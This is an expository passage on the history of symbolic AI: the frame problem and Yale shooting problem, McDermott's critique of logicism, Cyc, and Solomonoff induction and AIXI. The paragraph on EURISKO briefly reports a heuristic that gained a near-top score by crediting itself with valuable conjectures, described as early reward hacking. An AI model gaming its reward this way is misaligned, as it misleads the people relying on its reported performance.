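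Logic was attractive partly because it can express so much, including incomplete knowledge. Suppose three blocks stand in a row. The left one is green, the right one is blue, and nobody knows the colour of the middle one. There must still be a green block directly to the left of one that isn't green. If the middle block is green, it is directly to the left of the blue one, and if it isn't, the left block is directly to the left of it. A picture or a table of colours must either show a colour for the middle block or leave a gap, but a logical program can reason through both cases. Moore (1982) argued that only systems based on logic had dealt with problems of this kind, and that perhaps only such systems could.

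Kurt Gödel had also proved in 1929 that standard first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", has complete proof rules, which means that whatever follows from a set of sentences can be proved from them. Given enough time, a program could find the proof. But in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell when a sentence does not follow, so a search for a proof may go on for ever. Even when a proof exists, each new fact, though easy to add, gives the program more steps to try. Theorem-proving programs of the late 1960s ran into the same combinatorial explosion as GPS. Moore replied that these experiments did not show that logic had to be inefficient.

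### The frame problem

The airport example avoids another difficulty because its sentences don't specify times. The program can use `at(car, home)` at any point in the deduction, even after the walk, without checking whether the car is still there. It could also keep using `at(I, desk)` after the traveller has left the desk.

McCarthy's remedy was the situation calculus, in which each fact holds in a particular situation and each event leads to a new one. Hanks and McDermott (1986) illustrate what goes wrong in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*. John wakes up, so he is awake in the next situation. Then he eats breakfast. Everybody would assume he is still awake, but this doesn't follow, because no sentence rules out that breakfast puts him to sleep.

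Someone could add the sentence "anyone awake before breakfast is awake after it". McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called sentences like this frame axioms. In an example about making a telephone call, they had to state that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. In 1969 they identified the frame problem, which is that a program would need an enormous number of these axioms. With 100 facts and 50 kinds of event, there are 5,000 combinations. If each event changes four facts, 200 sentences describe the changes and 4,800 describe what stays the same.

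The natural solution is to assume that facts persist unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic can't express such a default because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. People do withdraw conclusions when they learn more. A student who meets an adviser on Thursdays expects a meeting next Thursday, until the adviser mentions a trip. Around 1980, McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, and McDermott with Jon Doyle each published a nonmonotonic logic, in which conclusions drawn by default can be withdrawn. McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. A fact then persists through an event unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

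### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale, tested this approach on a simple story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Under the axioms, loading the gun makes it loaded, and shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them. The death counts as an abnormality because being alive normally persists. No axiom links waiting to any change. The obvious conclusion is that the person dies, but two accounts satisfy the logic equally well.

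| | Expected account | Unwanted account |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After the shot | Dead | Alive |
| The abnormality | The shot ends a life | The gun becomes unloaded during the wait |

Circumscription rejects an account only if another account removes at least one of its abnormalities and adds no new ones. Each of these two accounts has a single, different abnormality, so neither eliminates the other. The logic then allows only conclusions that hold in both, such as "the person is alive or dead". Hanks and McDermott showed that the problem also arises in Reiter's logic and in McDermott's own.

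People prefer the expected account because they follow the story forwards in time. Yoav Shoham turned this into a rule that abnormalities should happen as late as possible, and Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription to express such a preference. Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied. Circumscription had been attractive because one simple addition to logic was supposed to give sensible defaults for any subject. Now somebody had to work out the sensible conclusions separately and then design an axiom to produce them. Shoham's rule also fails in other stories. If someone parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, the rule implies that the thief came at the last possible moment.

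More solutions followed. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989), Baker and Ginsberg proposed that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. They admitted that, after so many responses, it was hard to imagine what another could contribute. In 1991 Reiter showed that ordinary logic is enough for many domains if each fact has one sentence listing everything that can change it. For example, the gun is loaded after an event if and only if the event was loading it, or it was already loaded and the event was neither firing nor unloading it. Waiting isn't on the list, so the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills the person. With 100 facts, 100 such sentences replace the 4,800 frame axioms.

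Reiter's method is a good answer to the technical problem, but it requires an author who can list every relevant cause, and nobody can do that in daily life. The qualification problem is a related difficulty with listing the conditions for an action. McCarthy's rule for driving to the airport doesn't mention petrol, keys or a flat tyre, and any longer rule would still leave something out.

### McDermott's critique

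McDermott had been a committed logicist. McDermott (1978), in *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!*, defended the use of logic's theory of meaning in AI, and McDermott (1982), in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, offered a logical treatment of time, causes and persisting facts. Reichgelt (1987) listed McDermott among the main logicists, along with McCarthy, Hayes, Robert Moore, James Allen and Jerry Hobbs. But in *A Critique of Pure Reason*, which circulated in 1986 and appeared the next year, McDermott argued that the programme rested on a false premise. The logicist argument, as McDermott reconstructed it, has five parts:

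1. Intelligent programs need a great deal of knowledge.
2. They must represent this knowledge somehow.
3. Researchers can and should write the knowledge down before they write the programs, since otherwise they will oversimplify it to get something running.
4. The notation needs a precise meaning, and the only candidate is the theory that the logician Alfred Tarski developed, in which names stand for objects and sentences are true or false of a possible state of the world.
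5. A significant share of the inferences that people make are deductions.

McDermott attacked the premise about deduction, not the need for knowledge, which few people in AI would have disputed. The plan to write the knowledge down first depends on that premise. What follows deductively from a set of sentences doesn't depend on which program does the deducing, so researchers can judge the sentences before writing a program. But if most useful inferences are not deductions, the sentences alone don't determine what a program should conclude, and researchers can find out only by deciding how the program will reason.

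McDermott thought that few interesting inferences are deductions. Someone who infers how a soda cup came to be empty is choosing a likely explanation, not proving one. People also act on plans that they cannot prove will work. McDermott considered six defences of logicism and rejected them all. One was that nonmonotonic logic would supply the missing inferences, but the Yale shooting problem had just made that much harder to believe. Another was based on the success of logic programming, in which programs consist of logical rules. Japan had made logic programming the basis of its Fifth Generation computer project.

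### The replies

In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy conceded much of the criticism but continued to defend logic. McCarthy agreed that inferring the cause of the empty cup takes more than deduction, but held that deduction is still an essential part of it. Similarly, when people plan, they reason almost deductively within a simplified model of a situation and use other kinds of reasoning to decide whether the model fits. McCarthy didn't think logic programming could supply all the logic that intelligent programs need. McCarthy's group had already produced two solutions to the shooting problem within months. McCarthy argued that logic was "the only game in town" and that critics could win only by finding a different method that was much better and not just logic in another form.

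*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned draft in McCarthy's files, argues that the important question is which inferences a machine can usefully carry out as deductions, whether or not people make them that way. Somebody who has never studied geometry may just see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. Geometry turned this into a deduction after long foundational work, and the draft argues that commonsense physics might develop the same way. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but "after many years of foundational work" sets no date by which failure would count against it.

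*Computational Intelligence* published McDermott's paper with commentaries from other researchers. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, brought up disillusioned Communists who oppose Communism more fiercely than born conservatives do, but conceded that McDermott was too reasonable to fit the comparison. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed with much of the critique. Doyle pointed out that most of the deductions available to an agent are a waste of time, and that the agent's goals determine which ones are worth making. One agent could therefore be brilliant and another useless even if they had identical beliefs. But Doyle saw no need to give up writing specifications first, as long as they covered preferences and plans as well as facts.

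Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough. They saw logic as a language for showing that a line of reasoning is sound, not as a way of finding it. They also rejected the plan to write down all the knowledge first. When they built expert systems, programs that advise on specialized problems, they learned what knowledge was missing by letting an expert watch the program make mistakes.

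Contradictions were a further problem, because in ordinary logic a single one lets a program prove anything. A program that holds both "the plant is safe" and "the plant is not safe" can deduce "the plant is safe or the moon is cheese" from the first statement, and then use the second to conclude "the moon is cheese". Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, argued that knowledge from many sources is always inconsistent, and used the safety of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California as an example. Deduction works well within each small theory of the plant, but when two theories disagree, people have to debate and negotiate. Some logics block this inference, but that doesn't help anyone decide which theory to believe.

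### Birnbaum and the definition of AI

By the time of McDermott's paper, the argument was also about what should count as AI. In an earlier presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Nilsson had recommended studying knowledge expressed in logic-like sentences. In *A More Rational View of Logic* (subtitled "Up Against The Wall, Logic Imperialists!"), Pentland and Fischler objected that this defined the field far too narrowly.

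Birnbaum (1991) gave the fullest version of this charge in *Rigor mortis*. In a reply to McDermott, Nilsson had written that AI researchers had no special claim on procedures, unlike declarative knowledge, because procedures belonged to computer science in general. Birnbaum took this to mean that AI was distinguished by its use of declarative sentences, not by the problems it studied. Research on vision, memory, attention, emotion or the control of movement might then be excellent computer science without being AI. Birnbaum called this a political proposition, not a scientific one.

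The charge is partly fair. No experiment could show that vision lies outside AI, and defining AI that way would prevent any success in vision from counting against logicism. But Birnbaum had to infer the exclusion from Nilsson's remark, and also quoted Nilsson as expecting that successful systems would probably combine several techniques. Birnbaum also credited the logicists with insisting that what a program knows matters more than the details of how it processes that knowledge, and with winning most of the argument for declarative knowledge.

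In passing, Birnbaum also doubted that proving programs correct would ever be possible or useful in software engineering. That doubt has aged badly.

### Logic as a checker

Hewitt had observed that one machine can produce a proof and another can check it later, using only its text. Modern proof systems depend on this separation. In Lean, the system that AlphaProof used, a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. The proof can come from a mathematician, a search program or a language model that often makes mistakes, because a faulty proof fails the check and the model can try again.

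Engineers do the same for software. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took experts about 20 person-years, but language models can now write much of such a proof. McCarthy had suggested in the early 1960s that, instead of debugging their programs, people should prove them correct and have a computer check the proofs. Some researchers now hope to get safety guarantees for AI systems in a similar way.

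The success of proof checking supports McCarthy's proposal to use a formal language, because a machine can verify conclusions that no person has time to check when the sentences have an exact meaning. It does not support the idea that deduction is the main way to reach those conclusions. The model that writes a proof has learned from examples which facts are likely to matter and which steps to try, and choosing them is the problem of relevance that Bar-Hillel raised in 1958. Proof checking also does not show that people can write common sense down as axioms, which Douglas Lenat's Cyc project tried to do. Language models have gone a long way towards McCarthy's original goal of a program that people can improve by telling it things, but people tell them things in English, and the models don't store their general knowledge as logical sentences.

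A proof's usefulness also depends on whether its premises are true and what statement it proves. A program proved free of memory-error crashes on inputs up to a certain size may still crash on a larger input, or run without crashing and do the wrong thing. Similarly, a proof checker could confirm every step in a proof that a plan gets someone from the desk to the airport, but the plan would fail if the car had no petrol.

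## Knowledge and the Cyc project

McCarthy's airport example needed only a few premises. By the 1980s some researchers had concluded that a program's competence depends mainly on how many premises it has. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum called this the knowledge principle in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Feigenbaum was a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build DENDRAL, the program that worked out the structure of molecules, and Lenat had studied there. They held that a system performs well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use, including facts, concepts, methods and rules of thumb. In a longer 1991 version of the paper, they wrote that a program without knowledge has only search and reasoning left, "and that isn't enough".

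Their best evidence was DENDRAL. For one chemical formula, C₂₀H₄₃N, there were about 42.9 million ways to connect the atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduced this to 14.7 million, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum reduced it to 1.3 million. Basic chemistry reduced it to 1.1 million, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance left a single candidate. But the last step also used a new measurement of the sample, so knowledge of chemistry doesn't account for the whole reduction.

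By 1987 there were thousands of expert systems, and many needed only 50 to 1,000 if-then rules to do a narrow job competently. Their reasoning was simple. MYCIN, which gave advice on infections, just worked backwards through every relevant rule.

Lenat and Feigenbaum went further with their "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis, which stated that intelligent behaviour doesn't require any sophisticated reasoning procedure that nobody has invented yet. This comes close to claiming that knowledge is enough for intelligence, but they also counted reasoning strategies as knowledge. If a system needed a new way of reasoning, somebody could write it down and call it knowledge, so it is hard to see what could refute the hypothesis.

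Expert systems were also brittle. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose a rusty car with measles because of its reddish spots. An engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general knowledge of electronics, then on common sense about machines, such as turning them off and on again, or can remember how a car engine once failed. Lenat and Feigenbaum's breadth hypothesis was that coping with the unexpected often requires both falling back on more general knowledge and drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields.

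### AM and EURISKO

Lenat had come to this view through two programs he wrote. The first, AM (the Automated Mathematician), was his 1976 doctoral project. It started with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics. One heuristic was to try a more general version of any concept that had very few examples. AM arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers, and Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. However, Lenat had to recognize the primes in the output and name them. AM eventually stopped making discoveries, and adding heuristics restarted them only for a short time.

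EURISKO, its successor, could also invent and change heuristics. In 1981 and 1982 it helped Lenat win a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%. One of its new heuristics earned almost the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of any valuable conjecture. This was an early case of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. EURISKO eventually ran out of discoveries too.

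Lenat and Feigenbaum compared AM and EURISKO to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the trees. They thought learning depends on what the learner already knows, and that the two programs had started with far too little knowledge. Lenat believed people avoid getting stuck this way because they can draw analogies from a vast store of common sense. For example, a doctor might think of an infection as an invasion and try to contain it.

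The diagnosis is plausible, but nobody had tested it. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown had suggested another reason for AM's success and EURISKO's difficulties. AM stored mathematical ideas as short LISP programs. A small change to such a program often produces another meaningful idea, but the same kind of change to a heuristic usually produces nonsense. Other researchers couldn't check either explanation, because Lenat never released the code. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained in 1984 that his descriptions of AM left out too much for anyone to reproduce it.

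### How Cyc worked

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, formed by American companies. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a plan to enter by hand a one-volume encyclopedia and everything its writers assumed their readers already knew. Entering this unstated knowledge soon became the main work. Lenat (1995) gave examples of it: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

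At first, Cyc stored its knowledge in frames, records that each describe one concept. Around 1990 the team moved to CycL, a language based on formal logic. In *Conciliating approaches to AI* (1990), a note to Lenat and his collaborator R. V. Guha, McCarthy wrote that Cyc had recently adopted more logic and that his approach and theirs seemed largely compatible.

Most assertions in Cyc were true only by default, so it could withdraw conclusions after receiving new information, as in the nonmonotonic logics. To stop contradictions from spreading, the team divided the assertions into contexts called microtheories. In a context for Christian belief, Jesus is the son of God, and in one for Islamic belief, God has no son. Each context can be consistent although the two together are not, and both can inherit what they share, such as the existence of one God, from a broader context. This dealt with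 part of Hewitt's objection about inconsistent knowledge, but somebody had to assign every assertion to the right context. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, and choosing one could take a trained specialist several minutes.

Cyc's inference engine combined assertions to answer questions. A general theorem prover was too slow, so the team eventually added more than 1,000 special-purpose modules, each fast at one kind of reasoning. Unless these modules count as knowledge, Cyc needed a great deal of engineering besides knowledge, contrary to the idea that knowledge is all there is to intelligence.

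Lenat and colleagues worked through one inference in detail. It begins with two sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader knows at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon. A program needs something like this:

1. Wellington's sadness was a reaction to Napoleon's death. People react to an event only if they are conscious of it, so Wellington was conscious of the death.
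2. To be conscious of an event, a person must be alive and must either witness it or hear of it.
3. Nobody can be in two places at once. Wellington was not on St Helena, so he must have heard of the death.
4. News of an event comes after the event, so Wellington was alive after Napoleon died.
5. A person lives for a single continuous stretch of time, so Napoleon's life was over by then. Wellington therefore outlived him.

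The general rules about people come from the Cyc researchers, but the argument also needs smaller facts, such as where Wellington was. The first step is a guess, because the eight-word text doesn't include the reason for Wellington's sadness. The researchers also asked why no reader is surprised that Wellington heard the news. To explain this, they needed to add that news of famous people spreads, that enemies take an interest in each other, and that European countries were in regular contact. Wellington would probably never have known if Napoleon's barber had died that day. To explain why people pass news on at all, the researchers entered a tree of human goals that included curiosity and self-importance.

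### Smith's and Copeland's objections

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, reviewed Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* in 1991. He thought they had jumped from broad intuitions to detailed plans without the conceptual work in between. He also argued that what a representation means depends on how an agent uses it while taking part in the world. An encyclopedia doesn't have to use its entries this way because its readers do. Smith complained that with Cyc's ontology, its inventory of the kinds of things that exist, Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed "in a relatively modest time-period, to accomplish what others spend lives on".

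Lenat and Feigenbaum replied in the same volume of the journal. They still held that researchers understood intelligence too poorly to settle such questions in advance, and should build a very large system and see what went wrong. In their original paper they had written that Cyc didn't need to see or move, only to have descriptions of seeing and moving that were good enough for it to understand people who did.

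The philosopher Jack Copeland objected in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997) that Cyc treated a substance as the set of all its instances. On that definition, if all the gold in the universe vanished except for one person's gold teeth, gold would be the same thing as that set of teeth. He predicted that such mistakes would do little harm while Cyc was small but would disrupt it as it grew.

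Lenat later answered this kind of worry with a story about a rival Japanese project. The top level of its ontology divided things into those with souls and those without, and it put large trees in the first group and small trees in the second. The only consequence was that the builders had to state twice that trees need water. In Lenat's view, a poor ontology makes a knowledge base longer, but not wrong.

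That is a good answer about trees, but it doesn't help with the Yale shooting problem, another of Copeland's examples. Guha had proposed that Cyc choose the account with the fewest changes that have no possible cause in its knowledge base. The knowledge base includes the fact that shooting people kills them, so the victim's death has a possible cause, but it has no possible cause for the gun becoming unloaded during the wait before the shot. Copeland pointed out that this works only until somebody adds the true and obvious fact that removing the bullets unloads a gun. Both changes then have a possible cause, and Cyc can't choose between the accounts.

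### Forecasts and costs

Lenat and Feigenbaum made a testable forecast. They expected a program to learn faster the more it knew. For roughly the first decade, people would have to enter knowledge by hand. Past a threshold, Cyc would learn faster by reading, and after about another decade it would have "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". It would then go beyond what people know by running its own experiments. They called the evidence for this programme moderate and said the evidence that it could succeed before 2000 was only suggestive. In 1990 Lenat and Guha put Cyc's chance of success at 50 to 60%.

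The 1985 paper included an even more specific test. Each new encyclopedia article then required dozens of new common-sense concepts, and the team guessed that after the first few thousand articles, only about one new concept would be needed for every ten articles. But the team moved away from entering whole articles, so the number of new concepts per article was no longer a natural measure of progress.

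The predicted date for reaching the threshold kept getting later. In 1990 the team expected to reach it by 1995. In 1995 Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by itself within ten years. In 2001 he hoped that volunteers on the internet would bring it to 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as he thought a typical person knows. In 2016, when Cyc still could not educate itself by reading, he described it as essentially done and said that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge.

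Liu, in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project from 2025, gives the final figures, which can be set beside the early estimates.

| | Knowledge to enter | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 1985 | About 30,000 encyclopedia articles | 150 person-years |
| Estimate of 1986 | At least 250,000 rules | At least 1,000 person-years, probably twice that |
| Estimate of 1987 | Under a million frames | About 200 person-years, $50 million, ten years |
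| Final figures | About 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years, $200 million, 40 years |

The amounts of knowledge are hard to compare, because one frame can hold many assertions and one assertion can replace millions. For example, 10,000 groups of animals and plants form about 50 million pairs, such as mice and moose. One assertion can cover all the pairs by stating that two groups don't overlap unless one is known to include the other. The effort is easier to compare. The upper estimate from 1986 was about right, and the 1987 estimate was too low by a factor of ten.

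The overrun matters mainly because Cyc never began to teach itself. Lenat got ten times the labour and four times the money that he and Feigenbaum had asked for in 1987, so a lack of resources can't explain that failure. The cost of each assertion did fall, from about $5 before 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. This might be because existing knowledge made it easier to add more, but it might also be because business rules, which customers have already written down, are easier to enter than common sense.

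### What outsiders could test

Few people outside the project tested Cyc. In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, brought a long list of common-sense questions to a demonstration but could try only a handful, with mixed results. In 2003 Project Halo, financed by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had three teams encode part of a chemistry textbook and then tested their programs on unseen exam questions. The entry from Cycorp, the company that had taken over Cyc, scored lowest, although it was the only one with a large store of common sense. This is weak evidence about Cyc as a whole, because school chemistry may not require much common sense, but more comparisons of this kind were needed.

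Cycorp's secrecy prevented most outside tests of Cyc. The company released a small part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017. A larger version was available to researchers until about 2019. Most papers about Cyc described ways to add knowledge, and few measured how well the system performed. The most direct test of the breadth hypothesis would have been to run the full system with and without its common-sense knowledge and compare the results, but nobody outside the company could do this.

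Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". The system was meant to find suitable patients for a clinical study and explain its reasoning. People had to add medical information and a new interface for the project, much as they would for an ordinary expert system.

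Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is still no evidence of its general intelligence. The project's secrecy makes the record incomplete, but a company with a machine that could educate itself would have had good reason to show it. It is hard to dispute Liu's conclusion that Cyc's approach was not sufficient in practice, but this does not settle whether some other system of hand-written symbols could be intelligent. Lenat and Guha had hoped that a failure might at least reveal what was wrong with the symbolic approach. Copeland warned that the project might instead collapse under the difficulty of the task and teach researchers little.

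### Language models and hand-entered knowledge

Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) want to try again in a different way. Two of them, Michael Witbrock and Blake Shepard, had worked with Lenat on Cyc. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, the group reports on a workshop of more than 50 people and proposes an open collection of knowledge modules that engineers could install as easily as a software library. Each piece of knowledge would have a source and a context. The group doesn't expect the collection to become intelligent by itself. They want it to supply robots with knowledge that each project now builds from scratch, and to help people and programs identify false information.

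Part of their case is already outdated. They wrote that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic, but AI systems now prove major theorems. Their argument about trust is stronger. A language model's knowledge is mostly implicit, and it is hard to guarantee when the model will use it correctly, whereas people can inspect and correct a written collection of knowledge.

Language models acquired common sense by learning, which Lenat and Feigenbaum had thought impractical. They had written that learning could not get a program to the threshold, so people would have to build the "seed" by hand. A language model starts with random weights and learns by predicting text. It can explain why Wellington must have outlived Napoleon, although nobody entered a rule about how long people live. Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the vain hopes of people who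 wanted a simple theory of intelligence. But they claimed only that entering knowledge by hand was the fastest method in the 1980s, when computers were far too small for today's models. They were right that a learner who knows almost nothing learns slowly, since language models need far more text than any person could read.

It is less clear whether the models vindicate the knowledge principle. Their broad knowledge lets them handle questions that an expert system could not have, as the breadth hypothesis predicts. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic*, wholeheartedly agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of knowledge of the world, but doubted that logic alone was the way to represent it. But Lenat and Feigenbaum also held that much of the knowledge must be explicit, and very little of it is in language models. Reasoning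 also adds something to knowledge, since the same model often solves harder problems if it works through them step by step before answering. If everything in the weights counted as "knowledge", including the ability to reason, the principle would be true by definition.

Shortly before Lenat died in August 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc. The model would supply fluency and breadth, and Cyc would check its answers. Cyc could list the assertions behind a conclusion, and engineers could correct any that were false. Engineers still have no equally reliable way to find and correct a single fact inside a language model.

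## Universal prediction and AIXI

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a program needed a great deal of knowledge before it could learn much. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff had described a method of prediction that starts with no knowledge of the world and can still learn any pattern a computer could produce. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended the method to an agent called AIXI, which both predicts and acts. Hutter made the case for AIXI mathematically, so it is unusually clear what the theorems do and don't cover.

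### Solomonoff induction

Suppose someone has seen the bits 01010101 and wants to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method considers every program whose output begins with those bits. A program $\ell$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Here are five such programs, with lengths from an invented programming language.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight, in units of 1/16,384 | Next bit |
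|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 for ever | 8 | 64 | 0 |
| Print 01 four times, then 0 for ever | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Print 01 four times, then 1 for ever | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Print "01010101", then 0 for ever | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Print "01010101", then 1 for ever | 14 | 1 | 1 |

The programs that continue with 0 have a total weight of 69, and those that continue with 1 have a total weight of 5. The method therefore gives 0 a probability of 69/74, or about 93%. If the next bit is 0, the method discards the two programs that predicted 1. If the bit after that is 1, it also discards the two that print zeros forever, leaving only the alternating program.

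The full method uses all programs, and infinitely many of them fit any data. They run on a fixed reference machine $U$, a computer that can run any program. If $x$ is the data so far, then

$$P(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)},\qquad P(a\mid x)=\frac{P(xa)}{P(x)},$$

where the sum covers the programs whose output starts with $x$, and $P(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the next bit is $a$.

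A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million alternating bits has a very low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Solomonoff induction gives more weight to simpler explanations, in line with Occam's razor, but it never discards a complicated one that still fits the data.

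### The error bound

The method also works for sources that involve chance, such as a biased coin, if a program can compute their probabilities. In this version, a mixture $\xi$ combines the forecasts of all computable sources. Each source starts with the weight $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. If the true source is $\mu$, the total expected squared error of the forecasts has a limit:

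$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

Here $\xi_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the probabilities that the mixture and the true source give to a 1 at step $t$. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give a proof adapted from Hutter's. They add up the errors on both possible bits, so their limit is twice as large. The proof has three main steps:

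1. The true source is part of the mixture, with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The mixture therefore gives any data at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that the true source gives it.
2. If the forecasts are scored by their surprise in bits (the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened), the mixture's total score can be worse than the true source's by at most $K(\mu)$ bits, however long the data are.
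3. A standard inequality turns this limit on surprise into a limit on squared error.

For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the expected total squared error of the forecasts is at most about 35 over all time. On average, the forecasts could be off by 0.5 at most about 139 times, or by 0.1 at most about 3,500 times.

No practical learning method has a guarantee this general. But the limit grows with the complexity of the source. A 100-bit description is only about a dozen typed characters long, and for a source that takes a megabyte to describe, the limit is about 2.8 million. The limit also covers only observations, not the computation between them.

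### The AIXI formula

A predictor only watches, whereas AIXI has to act. In each cycle $k$, it takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Its life ends after cycle $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

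It is easiest to read from right to left.

- The last sum is a form of Solomonoff induction. Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment, taking in actions and putting out observations and rewards. The sum adds the weights of the programs that reproduce the whole history and then continue with one particular future.
- The bracket adds up the rewards in that future.
- The alternating maxima and sums cover every possible future up to the end of the agent's life. They choose the best action wherever the agent has a choice, and average over what the environment might do in reply. The first "arg max" selects the action that starts the best plan.

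Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers at each step, and only two programs still fit its history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. In both programs, the left lever always gives a reward of 1. The right lever always gives 0 in the shorter program and 3 in the longer one. With one pull remaining, the left lever is better, because the right one gives only 0.6 on average. With ten pulls remaining, always pulling the left lever gives a total of 10. Trying the right lever once and then keeping to the better one gives 9 with a probability of 80% and 30 with a probability of 20%, an average of 13.2. AIXI therefore tries the right lever, even though it has no separate rule for exploring.

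AIXI thus combines three principles: prediction, the pursuit of reward, and exhaustive search. The search runs into the same combinatorial explosion as in chess. With four actions and 16 possible responses in each cycle, looking ten cycles ahead involves about $10^{18}$ futures.

### What Hutter claimed

Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his). He argued that it could learn any learnable task, and probably better than any other unbiased agent, but he also described it as more a theory or definition than an algorithm. This is an extreme claim of sufficiency in principle, because nobody could build AIXI even with unlimited money and time.

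The formula contains planning and a perfect memory, but no logic, language or creativity. Hutter expected these abilities to emerge because they help an agent collect reward. He regarded deduction as a limiting case of prediction, in which all the probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, and wrote that it would be "very interesting to show" that AIXI learns to reason logically. He had proved some of his claims about AIXI's abilities, but most remained open. A reasonable argument for them is that if reasoning is the only way to earn a high reward in some environment, an agent that earns it must at least act as if it reasoned. But AIXI could get the same result by checking every possible future, so the argument does little to explain how an agent with limited computing power would come to reason.

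A Google DeepMind group that includes Hutter and his former student Shane Legg describes exactly what is optimal about AIXI. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain, other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Legg and Hutter had turned this average into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

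$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^{\pi}.$$

Here $V_\nu^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score, but this is not independent evidence of its intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI. Nobody can compute the score exactly, but Legg and Veness worked on a version for practical tests in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

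Critics have also questioned the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights matter a great deal because an agent could score well in simple environments that no person would ever face and still be poor at most human work. Restricting the measure to tasks that interest people would help, but someone would then have to choose those tasks.

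### Incomputability

Nobody can run AIXI, because it would have to find every program that reproduces its history, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever produce more output.

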